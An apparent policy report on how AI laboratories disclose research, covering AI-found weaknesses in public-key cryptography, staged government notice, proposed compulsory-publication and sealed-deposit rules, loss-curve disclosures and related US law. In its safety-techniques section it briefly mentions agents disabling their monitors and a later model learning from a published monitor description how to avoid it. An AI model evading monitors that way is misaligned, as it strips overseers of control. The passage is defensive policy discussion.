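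Nobody has proved that these calculations are hard to reverse. Cryptographers trust them because decades of public attempts have failed. A mathematical weakness is a shortcut, possibly a small one, that makes the reversal easier. The best public attack on a standard 256-bit elliptic curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, far more than any computer can manage. A shortcut that needed 2¹⁰⁰ steps would remove much of the safety margin but still be impractical, while one that needed 2⁷⁰ might let a rich government break individual keys. The companies haven't revealed how much easier their discoveries make the reversal.

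A vendor can sometimes patch a software flaw in days, but a mathematical weakness in a cryptographic method affects every product that uses it, even if the programmers made no mistakes. Both ends of a connection have to support the replacement, so a bank can't drop the old method until its customers' devices do. Many organisations first have to find out where they use the old method.

NSA (2026) warned that the chips and digital signatures with which some devices check their own built-in software may be impossible to update, so owners may have to replace the hardware. The agency has estimated that new cryptography can take 20 years or more to reach every national security system, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. National Security Agency Issues Update on Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. Switching to new cryptography also doesn't protect messages that an adversary has already copied and stored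 in the hope of reading them later.

A replacement already existed in post-quantum cryptography, a family of methods designed to withstand quantum computers, which could break both RSA and elliptic curves if anyone built a large enough one. NIST had published standards for it, and governments were already planning the switch. Accounts of the US deadline differ. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reported that an executive order had moved the deadline from 2035 to 2030. *Feds: AI firms disclosed 'recent discoveries' on cryptography* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that agencies still have until 2035 to finish but must convert their most important systems by 2030 or 2031, depending on the use.

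### From private reports to the joint statement

In their joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote that they had found the weaknesses separately "in recent months", had reported them promptly, and had consulted the government on what to disclose and when. No reporting law clearly required the reports. A mathematical discovery injures nobody and involves no deception by the model, so it falls outside the states' definition of a critical safety incident. Because the companies withheld the exact dates, outsiders can't check how quickly they reported the weaknesses.

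Faisal (2026), in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*, later relayed a Reuters report that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had paused their AI cryptography research at the NSA's request. Anthropic paused in October and Google in November, and news of OpenAI's pause came out on 30 November. The NSA therefore probably knew about at least some of the work by October.

| Date | What the public learned | Who else had private information |
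| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2 December | OpenAI had paused its cryptography research | The US government |
| 2 December | AI companies had found weaknesses in some cryptography now in use | Cloudflare, which helps run and protect many websites |
| 3 December | The discovery was new, valid and separate from Anthropic's published research, and the press linked it to Anthropic and OpenAI | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) |
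| 5 December | Both companies had found weaknesses with unreleased models, and the NIST post-quantum standards were unaffected | No further recipients named |

The table gives the dates when Cloudflare and the NCSC acknowledged what they knew, but both must have heard earlier. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists that the agency had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reported that Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers, and that he referred questions about who made the discovery to the NSA.

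Anthropic handled another cryptographic finding much more openly. In November it privately showed several cryptographers a theoretical quantum attack on problems involving lattices, the regular grids of points behind the main post-quantum standards. It published the work on 30 November. A group of outside experts, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, concluded that the attack would take more computation than known attacks on those standards. Publication was safe because nobody could use the result, and it let independent experts correct the more alarming headlines. No independent group has published a similar review of the secret weaknesses.

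### Conflicting descriptions of the threat

On 2 December the NSA called the discoveries, alongside quantum computing, "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The same day, it and two other agencies said in a joint statement that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements.

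Both descriptions could be true. The NSA wrote its notice for operators of classified and military networks, who have to keep some secrets for decades and whose enemies can afford enormous computers, while the joint statement was for everyone. A threat could also be immediate for a few targets without being widespread. Whitehouse was more reassuring, telling journalists that there was "no immediate threat" and that he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. That suggests an attack would be expensive or difficult, but he gave no figures.

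The vague notices could also have led readers to put off switching to the new post-quantum standards, when the NSA wanted them to switch. The notices came two days after Anthropic's lattice papers, and Otto's report on the day of the notices linked the NSA's warning to those papers. A reader could have concluded that the new standards were the weak ones. Whitehouse cleared this up a day later, but the agencies could have prevented the confusion with one sentence in the original notice, without helping an attacker much.

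Investors also had to guess. Bitcoin owners authorise payments with signatures based on elliptic curves. The Rupture Brief put the price near $59,600 at the close on 1 December and near $43,200 on the afternoon of 5 December, a fall of about 28%. The joint statement lifted the price by about $1,400 within three minutes, but the gain did not last. Other news may have contributed to the fall. On 3 December somebody moved 50 bitcoin from each of four wallets inactive for nearly 17 years to more secure types of address. Anyone briefed before 2 December could have made a lot of money by betting against bitcoin, so a rule for staged notices should bar the people told first from trading on what they learn.

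### What the announcement gave away

The announcement showed other laboratories that an AI-assisted search for such weaknesses can succeed. It also showed that two companies had succeeded separately, so the result probably didn't depend on one team's luck or on a method that only one company had.

Suppose a search costs a rival $30 million and a working attack would be worth $100 million to it. If the rival puts its chance of success at 10%, the expected return is $10 million and the search isn't worth funding. If the announcement raises that estimate to 50%, the expected return is $50 million and the search is worth funding. These figures are invented, but even a modest change in the estimate could matter to a laboratory already considering such a search.

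The official advice also narrowed the search. The NSA told operators of national security systems to find and remove several unapproved methods, including some common on websites and in cryptocurrencies, and suggested larger versions of RSA as a stopgap. Within a day, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda had inferred from the guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought" (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). He also reasoned that the attack must run on ordinary computers, because the agencies had reported no progress in building quantum ones.

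Valsorda may be wrong, because the NSA does not currently approve any of those methods for national security systems and so had reason to remove them anyway. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, who had been briefed, gave organisations the broader advice to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was at risk (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*). But an expert attacker can make the same inference as Valsorda and test it, whereas a hospital's computer staff may not know how to interpret it. If the inference is right, withholding the algorithm's name did more to confuse ordinary defenders than to stop skilled attackers.

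Even preparations for an announcement can leak. Before Anthropic published its lattice work, a website appeared listing the review group's members and promising a statement. Knodel observed in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (2026) that people took the group's existence as a sign of catastrophe.

The idea of using AI to look for such weaknesses was public before the announcement. In September, *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) had argued that AI might break public-key encryption, and AI had been solving famous mathematical problems for months. The announcement confirmed a plausible guess, which is a smaller leak than revealing something nobody had considered.

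Silence would also have done harm, because few boards would have paid to replace working equipment early without an official warning. Organisations had been putting off replacing their encryption because a quantum computer able to break it might never exist. Whitehouse argued that the discovery had removed that excuse. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own replacement forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, and eight large technology companies urged everyone else to switch as soon as possible.

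### The same discovery under three rules

In a hypothetical case, a company discovers a practical attack on 1 September 2026. One disclosure rule would require the company to publish it in full within 24 hours, as in the Human Genome Project. A second would require full publication after 90 days, the usual limit for software flaws. Under a third, the company would report the attack confidentially to the government, which would issue a public warning without technical details on 2 December.

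| Who is affected | Publication within 24 hours | Publication after 90 days | Confidential report and staged notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defenders | Full details on 2 September, but no time to switch | Private warning for some, then full details on 30 November | A reason to hurry from 2 December, but no named method |
| Attackers | A usable method while most systems are exposed | The same, 89 days later | A clue about where to search |
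| Rival laboratories | The result and the technique | The same, 89 days later | Evidence that a search can succeed |
| Foreign governments | The same information as everyone else | The same as everyone else, unless told early | A classified briefing for some allies, and only the public warning for the rest |

If Anthropic and OpenAI finish their own switch on 30 June 2027, the latest date they have given, the 24-hour rule would expose them for 301 days and the 90-day rule for 212 days. Other organisations would be exposed for much longer. Britain's timetable gives even the highest-priority systems until the end of 2030.

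A 90-day deadline suits flaws that a vendor can patch, but no single company can replace an encryption method for the whole internet. Publishing the attack would not make a factory's old control equipment any easier to update. The advantage of the 24-hour rule is that nobody gets privileged access and any cryptographer can check the result at once. That would be worth having for a weakness as impractical as the one in the lattice papers, but publishing a practical attack that quickly would be reckless.

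Staged notice seems clearly better for a practical attack because defenders can start work before the attack is in circulation, even though the warning comes at almost the same time as publication would under the 90-day rule. But staged notice gives the US government information that others lack, and the NSA both protects American systems and spies on foreign communications. Until other countries change their encryption, the agency could use the weakness against them, much as China's intelligence service could use the flaws that companies must report there. The NSA has made any such secret less useful by urging a faster switch, though mainly against those who follow the advice.

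The staged rule also needs an end date, and the companies have given none. A reasonable version would name the affected algorithm fairly soon, so that organisations could decide which systems to convert first. It would keep the attack secret until the most important systems had switched or other laboratories had probably found it. Other laboratories could find it quickly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, quotes the investor Nic Carter's estimate that Chinese open-weight models are six to nine months behind, but puts the gap closer to 12. If the American models could find the weaknesses by October 2026, rivals might do so between April and October 2027.

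### Who should control the research

Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, distinguishes caution in publishing discoveries from slowing the research itself. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), she accepts that people may need time to fix deployed systems before a discovery becomes public. But she argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, and that encryption becomes trustworthy only by surviving serious attacks. She discloses in the essay that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

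Anthropic and OpenAI cited this argument on 5 December to defend their testing. Reuters reported the pauses the next day. The NSA was also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work, limit commercial AI users' ability to find weaknesses, and give the agency a first look at significant findings. A compulsory first look would replace the companies' voluntary reports with mandatory disclosure to an intelligence agency.

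One reasonable argument for a pause is that nobody can steal an attack that nobody has found, and intelligence officials feared that China might steal the companies' results. Mowshowitz thinks a pause could gain between a few months and two years, but defenders wouldn't know during that time which methods were about to fail. General progress in AI would continue, so the next attack would become easier for everyone to find. A short pause makes sense if organisations use it to replace old encryption and the companies use it to secure their models, but a permanent one makes less sense because other countries' laboratories don't have to follow it.

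In *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, Castro (2026) argues that the NSA's proposals would leave Americans more exposed by keeping researchers from finding weaknesses. Castro, who writes for a technology policy think tank, recalls that in 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device whose keys its agencies would have held. Matt Blaze, an outside computer scientist, found a serious flaw in it. Documents leaked in 2013 also showed that the NSA had influenced a NIST standard for generating keys to weaken it. Outsiders therefore have good reason not to rely on the agency's judgement alone.

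OpenAI's Sam Altman has defended letting the government decide "who sees what when", because cryptography matters so much to national security. Officials know things about foreign threats that companies don't. But two companies and one government now decide what everyone else may learn, and the public can't check how serious the weaknesses are or whether the secrecy has lasted too long. The NCSC's confirmation helps a little, although it comes from a close intelligence partner of the NSA.

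Independent experts could review the attacks while keeping them secret. The government could give a small group of outside cryptographers, including some from allied countries, access to the attacks in a secure room. A larger group would be more likely to leak them. The reviewers could publish their view of how urgent the danger is and when the details should be released, without revealing the methods. The review of the lattice papers shows that such experts can assemble within weeks.

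## Compulsory publication of AI research results

Some AI research results, such as a practical attack on encryption, are dangerous enough to keep secret for a while, but most are not. A law could require laboratories to publish their ordinary results within a day, as the Human Genome Project published its DNA sequence data, but nobody appears to have drafted one. Existing AI laws cover incidents, risk assessments and test results. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports on ARI's October framework, which covers companies' use of AI to develop new models, not the methods they discover.

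The closest proposal goes much further than the genome rule. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, published Plan A, which would delay superintelligence until 2040, in part by "forcing more transparency from AI labs", according to Axios' *First look* (2026). As Cotra (2026) describes it in *Total research transparency would be nice*, anyone could see almost everything an AI researcher can see, including training code and model designs, and could run any experiment a researcher can run. Model weights and customer data would stay secret. The plan needs no publication deadline, because outsiders would watch the research as it happened. But it depends on a deal in which the United States and China regulate AI together, so one country could not simply adopt it alone.

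Cotra, who works at METR, argues that outsiders often can't tell in advance which information will matter. For its May 2026 report on the risk of losing control of AI, METR had to tie every question to that risk and had no room to ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the companies' answers, and for months only a small group inside METR could discuss everything the companies had shared. When more people saw the material, they raised many points the group had missed.

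Cotra also concedes that the plan would nearly wipe out some very valuable intellectual property and give up much of the American lead over China. The AI Futures Project roughly guesses that about 67% of advances in algorithms would leak to secret projects, compared with 14% if researchers worked in sealed data centres and couldn't leave. It accepts the extra leakage because it worries more about badly informed regulation than about secret projects. That is a large risk to take based on a guess, especially as nobody can take back a published method that turns out to make existing open-weight models dangerous.

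### A specimen rule

The table sets out a narrower rule, invented for this comparison and modelled on the Bermuda Principles.

| Part | Specimen rule (invented) |
| --- | --- |
| Who must publish | Large frontier developers, as California defines them |
| Trigger | The developer first relies on a result, by using a method in a full-scale training run, using a measurement or safety technique in a decision about a model, or accepting a proof as correct |
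| Deadline | 24 hours |
| Recipient | The public, through the developer's website |
| Content | Enough detail for a competent outsider to check or repeat the result, but no weights or training data |
| Exemptions | Personal data, and details that would materially help someone build a weapon or attack an unrepaired system |
| Claiming an exemption | The developer sends the regulator the full result within 24 hours, and the exemption ends after 90 days unless the regulator renews it |

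The genome project could use the length of a DNA assembly as its trigger for disclosure, but a research idea has no comparable measure of readiness. Engineers may test a method for months before they trust it. It is easier to check when they began relying on a method than when it was ready, because reliance leaves evidence, such as the start date of a training run.

The rule does not exempt trade secrets, because nearly every useful training method is one and an exemption would cover most of what the rule was meant to release. It does need a way to handle dangerous details. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a code for safety researchers with four levels of disclosure and a procedure for ruling on hazardous information. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, earlier considered a similar range, from full release through partial or redacted release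 to none. Both schemes depend on researchers or institutions choosing to adopt them, whereas under the specimen rule a regulator would decide whether an exemption continued.

### Training methods and the case of o1 and R1

The example rule would leak the most when applied to a training method. A rival with enough computing power can use the method directly, and the inventor's advantage shrinks as others adopt it.

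OpenAI's o1 shows how much a company can reveal without publishing its method. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced that it had used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason at length before answering. It published test scores and charts showing that accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think about each question. It withheld the details of its training method. It also showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Rivals therefore learned that the approach worked and had a good idea of which methods to investigate.

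On 20 January 2025, 130 days later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with similar scores on some mathematics tests. DeepSeek published the weights and a paper explaining the method. During training, the model attempts each mathematics or coding problem several times, and a program checks the answers. Training then makes attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. An attempt with reward *r* gets a training signal of (*r* − *m*)/*s*, where *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. When two of eight attempts are right, each right one gets a signal of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

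In an early version, R1-Zero, this method raised accuracy on a competition mathematics test from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek also described two approaches that had not worked well, which could save other laboratories some failed experiments. It did not release its training data.

The 130 days between the releases of o1 and R1 don't measure how much OpenAI's announcement helped DeepSeek. DeepSeek had published its group-scoring method in February 2024, seven months before o1, and it previewed R1 only 69 days after o1 appeared, so it may already have been close to the result. Other published research had explored training models to reason, and OpenAI later accused DeepSeek of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models. To judge the announcement's effect, an outsider would need to know when DeepSeek started the project and what it would have tried without the announcement, and no public record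 contains either.

DeepSeek's paper offers a slightly better test of what publishing a full method adds to the knowledge that a result is possible. Within days, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, spent about $30 to reproduce the main effect in a small model that played a number game. That doesn't mean the group could have built R1, but people with very little money could now study the technique and improve it.

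A published method is also less useful without the data it was used with. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of publicly known recipes and public data collections from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data increased the computing efficiency of training by a factor of 12, and better recipes increased it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, data account for about two thirds of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

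This suggests that the specimen rule's exclusion of training data would protect much of a developer's lead. But the largest experiments used about 10¹⁹ operations, one ten-millionth of California's threshold for a frontier model. They also left out reinforcement learning, where DeepSeek's recipe mattered most, and couldn't include methods companies had kept secret.

### How far open-weight models trail

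The gap between the best closed and open-weight models roughly indicates how long secrecy now lasts. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed by about three months on average on its capability index. More recent guesses by Carter and Mowshowitz are longer, from six months to about 12 for Chinese open-weight models.

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. A model can do well on a benchmark its developer prepared for but worse on unfamiliar work, so benchmark scores may understate the lag. The estimates also tend to start from models available outside the companies, so the lag behind a laboratory's best internal model is longer.

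None of the estimates shows how much of the lag is due to secrecy. A company may trail because it lacks chips or good data, which publishing a rival's method would not provide. For a company that has the chips and data but not the method, compulsory publication could remove months of lag in a day.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Publishing a measurement can help overseers without revealing how to build anything. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026).

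During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that came next, the loss for that token is −ln *p*. The model's overall loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average over the whole text. A loss of 0.70 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 50%.

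OpenAI scored 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that loss on this sample fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times faster. An overseer who saw the change could ask the company what had caused it and whether its safety work was keeping up.

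Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, that they would not cross until they had reached a defined milestone in understanding and monitoring models. He expects new and possibly transformative abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, and he expects current methods of checking a model's behaviour to work less well there.

Pachocki acknowledges that the record "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) called it "great and rare transparency" and took it as evidence that pretraining still brings gains, which might lead a rival that had given up on large pretraining runs to reconsider. In a forum comment, *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous user gw (2026) combined the chart's labels with public remarks by OpenAI staff and inferred a gap of five to six months between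 two of the company's pretraining efforts. But a rival could not learn from the chart how to lower its own loss.

gw also thinks the acceleration may have an ordinary explanation. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once. On that view the sharp drop is partly a backlog clearing, and nobody should expect it to continue at the same rate. The published losses fit this account as well as they fit a lasting acceleration. An overseer would need OpenAI's records of computing power and research changes to choose between them.

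The numbers have other weaknesses. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the sample of code is small.

Loss also doesn't reflect what happens after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) found that open-weight reasoning models with the same loss still improved over time, at about half the speed of the best open-weight models. If that also held for closed models,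 a limit on loss could at most halve the pace of progress. Overseers would therefore need capability scores as well.

Comparing companies is even harder. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers the average loss per token. If two models predict the same file equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000, but one divides it into 1,400 tokens and the other into 1,800, their average losses are 0.71 and 0.56, and the second model appears far more advanced. A rule could avoid this by requiring companies to report the loss per character on a shared test text that none of them had trained on.

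Anthropic followed OpenAI 12 days later. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presents the company's loss curve and discusses the drawbacks of basing a limit on that measure. One drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push laboratories to get more out of reinforcement learning, which brings its own safety problems. The exchange shows that one company's openness can prompt another's without a law, but not that a company would publish a number that made it look reckless or slow. A legal duty would make the most difference in those cases. The specimen rule would require companies to publish each new measurement within 24 hours, so rivals would learn of a new model while it was still internal.

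### Safety techniques

Overseers mostly want safety techniques to spread to rival companies. If one company finds a better way to detect an agent disabling its monitor, every company with similar agents ought to use it.

Private sharing does not work well enough to replace publication. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies find it socially and legally difficult to give competitors detailed information in private. Their researchers therefore learn about one another's safety work mainly from papers, system cards and risk reports, which rarely include enough detail for others to copy the work. The specimen rule would address this lack of detail by requiring that an outsider be able to repeat the result.

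Safety research can also help a company build a more capable product. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems from people's judgements of which behaviour was better, partly as a safety technique. OpenAI later used a version of it to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT. A disclosure rule that covered safety research and exempted capability research would still have required the method to be published.

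Published safety techniques differ in how much they help attackers. A paper on training models to admit mistakes would help them very little, while the exact rules of a filter for biological questions might let them write questions that get past it. The specimen rule would exempt the filter's exact rules if they would materially help someone build a weapon. It doesn't clearly exempt the description of a monitor, even if a later model could learn from that description how to avoid the monitor, so a real law would need to exempt such descriptions too.

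Quickly published results may not have been checked by anyone else. Navaie found that none of the ten AI safety and alignment papers in a pilot sample cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its central claim. The sample was small and coded by one person, but even the upper estimate for the share of papers citing such a check was only 28%. A laboratory that adopted a rival's technique the day after publication could be relying on something that works only in the rival's own models.

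### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. This release is the closest AI has come to the genome project's practice of releasing first and correcting later.

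The withdrawals did little harm because nobody had built on the three papers, and a false proof in pure mathematics doesn't injure a patient or expose a computer network. Three out of 722 is about 0.4%, but that figure includes only the errors OpenAI acknowledged within a day.

Computer-checkable proofs make fast release safer. The Xena Project, which promotes the use of proof-checking software in mathematics, reported in November that about 45% of the papers, roughly 325, came with proof code. The software checks every step, so it catches mistakes such as sign errors, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended problem. The other 400 or so papers needed expert readers, and a rule that released hundreds of papers at a time could overwhelm those readers. The specimen rule could trigger publication automatically once the software has checked a paper's proofs,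 and allow a few weeks for the rest.

An overseer also needs to know about the failures. Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The 372 problems are therefore about 9% of those it tried. Without the total, a reader might think the model could solve almost any problem, just as a doctor may overrate a drug after seeing only the successful trials.

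When a paper presents a theorem proved by an AI, rivals get the theorem but not the model that proved it. They also learn that an AI can produce such proofs, which may encourage them to invest more in mathematical reasoning. The leak is small because the model, which is scarce and valuable, stays with its developer. If the result weakens encryption, however, the theorem itself is dangerous, and the specimen rule would exempt it from compulsory publication.

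| Result | What overseers gain | What rivals gain | What attackers gain | Release within 24 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training method | Knowledge of which risky practices companies use | A direct way to catch up, if they have data and computing power | Possibly a way to strengthen open-weight models | Too costly for most new methods |
| Loss measurement | A sign that progress is speeding up | The developer's position and timing | Almost nothing | Reasonable with a common definition, though it exposes internal models |
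| Safety technique | Evidence about how well safeguards work | The safeguard, and sometimes a better product | Sometimes a guide to avoiding it | Usually reasonable, without details that help attackers |
| Mathematical proof | Evidence of what an unreleased model can do | The theorem | Usually nothing | Reasonable for a computer-checked proof that weakens no security system |

### What laboratories publish now

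A deadline would conflict with how laboratories have treated their methods in recent years. In March 2023 OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware, training data and training method from its technical report on the model, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and made it harder for staff to get approval to publish.

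A broader measure, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, also shows a decline. Bommasani and other researchers scored companies on whether they disclose facts about their data, models and the effects of their products. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the fall overstates how much companies' behaviour changed because the index had added some harder questions. In June 2025 Bommasani and colleagues had already found "systemic opacity" in the industry, with the largest gaps in what companies disclosed about how they acquired data, kept models safe and secure, tested them before release and tracked their effects afterwards.

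Companies have recently become more willing to publish measurements and accounts of failures, but they still keep the methods behind their best models secret. OpenAI and Anthropic have published previously private loss records, and OpenAI allowed METR to investigate the Hugging Face attack and publish its findings. But for its May report, METR still couldn't ask open-ended questions about training, and companies could redact what they had told it.

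### Trade secrets as property

American law would make it hard to require publication of those methods. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data in order to sell pesticides, and objected that the agency could use or publish them.

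The result depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted its data. From 1972 to 1978, the statute guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets, so breaking that guarantee could be a taking that required payment. After 1978, the statute gave companies notice that the agency could disclose the data, so Monsanto could no longer expect secrecy for what it submitted in exchange for permission to sell a pesticide.

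*Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) limited the government's power to make companies disclose trade secrets in exchange for permission to sell a product. A federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts requirement that tobacco companies list each brand's ingredients, which the state could then publish. The companies had guarded their recipes for decades, and the lead opinion rejected the state's argument that letting them continue to sell a legal product gave them something valuable in return.

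For training methods, the specimen rule looks more like the Massachusetts law than the pesticide law. Developers don't need a federal licence to train or sell a model, so the government has no permit to offer in exchange for disclosure. A rule that covered only future discoveries would give fair warning, as the 1978 law did, but the *Philip Morris* decision suggests that warning alone may not be enough. The government could pay for the secrets, though a court might value a leading training method at billions of dollars. Like the genome project's funders, it could also make publication a condition of its support, such as research grants or access to public computing power. Companies that didn't need the help could refuse it, as Celera did.

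### Compelled speech

The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak. Courts are fairly lenient when a law requires a business to state plain facts about what it sells, a standard set in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). They are stricter when a law makes a company express an opinion. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, because the companies would have had to take positions on controversial questions.

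A loss figure is a plain fact, so a law requiring its disclosure would have a better chance than most of surviving in court. A law requiring an explanation of how dangerous a model might become would compel something closer to opinion. A research paper doesn't fit either category well. It consists mostly of facts but doesn't advertise a product, so a court could decide that the lenient standard doesn't apply to it.

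Developers have begun to use both arguments. In December 2025 xAI sued California over a law that requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. xAI claimed that the law took its trade secrets and compelled it to speak. In the same month, a presidential order directed the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws that might violate the First Amendment by requiring disclosures. The California law requires only a general summary, whereas the specimen rule requires a method in working detail. The specimen rule would therefore be very hard to defend if xAI won a final judgment, and it could still be unconstitutional if xAI lost.

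### Delayed release

With a longer deadline, competitors would gain less from the disclosures. If developers had to publish a training method 12 months after first using it, they could profit from the method while it was new, and outside researchers would still learn how past models had been built. The right delay depends on how long a lead normally lasts and how much harm losing it would do. If open-weight developers usually catch up within a year, they would learn fairly little from publication at 12 months.

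The same delay makes publication nearly useless for preventing an accident with the current model. To help prevent one, a regulator would need to receive the method confidentially from the start.

A developer could avoid publishing by never admitting that the delay period had begun. It might call a full-scale run an experiment, or change a setting every few months and claim that each version was a new method with a new deadline. The law could start the period at the first version and require publication of that version even if the developer had since replaced it. The law could also define a full-scale run by the computing power used, though a developer might then stop just short of the threshold.

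Vague publication is harder to prevent, because a paper can describe a method accurately and still leave out the two or three settings that make it work. The regulator could pay an independent team to try to reproduce the result in a small model, and inspect the company's code if the team fails. But some methods work only in large models, so a failure would not prove that the company had hidden anything.

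### Sealed deposit with a regulator

Under a sealed deposit, the developer writes a full account of a result when it first relies on the result, and lodges the account with a regulator. The law specifies when someone may open it, for example after a serious incident, on a court's order or after five years. Rivals learn nothing in the meantime, and an investigator later gets a description that the developer wrote before it knew what would go wrong.

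The developer could keep the file and deposit only its digital fingerprint, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the file. If the file is very short, however, a rival who saw the code could work out the contents. For example, if the file contained only a loss between 0.600 and 0.700, to three decimal places, the rival could quickly compute the codes for all 101 possible values and see which one matched. Adding a long random string to the file before computing the code prevents this.

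A matching fingerprint proves that nobody has changed the file, but its contents may still be false or incomplete. A dishonest company could deposit a description of a harmless method and use a different one. To catch this, inspectors could open a few deposits at random each year and compare them with the code and logs from the training run. A company could also deposit several conflicting accounts and later produce the one that suited it. Numbering every deposit and requiring the company to produce all of them would prevent this. A company that held the only copy might claim to have lost it, so the regulator should hold an encrypted copy, with the key held by a court or another independent body.

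That store would attract spies, because it would contain the methods of every leading developer. Splitting the key among several institutions would force a thief to break into more than one of them. Keeping the files on computers with no network connection would also help, but would slow access after an incident.

A sealed deposit is easier to defend in court than compulsory publication, since the government would not be giving the secret to competitors. But under *Monsanto*, if the law promised secrecy without exceptions and the government later published a dangerous method, it could have to compensate the company. The law would therefore have to set the conditions for opening a deposit before any company made one.

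## Economic evidence and race models on the cost of disclosure

A disclosure rule takes from a developer only the secrecy it would otherwise have kept. If rivals would have worked out a training method within six months, a developer that must publish it after a year loses almost nothing. Economists have measured how fast industrial secrets leak and what companies did when a law made them reveal more. Theorists have separately modeled whether companies racing to build a dangerous technology become more or less careful when they know more about one another.

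### How fast secrets leak without a rule

The best-known figures come from a survey of 100 American firms that the economist Edwin Mansfield published in 1985. Rivals generally knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. Details of how the product or process worked generally leaked within about a year.

Leakage looks slower when measured by citations. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* found that the most common lag before one firm cited another's work was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. But a company can know about a rival's result long before it publishes anything that builds on it, so Mansfield's survey is a better guide to how long a head start lasts.

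The survey is also four decades old, and it covered companies whose products often sold for years. Open-weight AI models trail the best closed ones by three to 12 months. If AI secrets leaked at the speeds Mansfield found, AI companies would often catch up through their own research before they learned a competitor's secret. The argument that secrets will leak anyway is therefore a good reason to make developers publish only if AI secrets leak faster than industrial secrets did in 1985.

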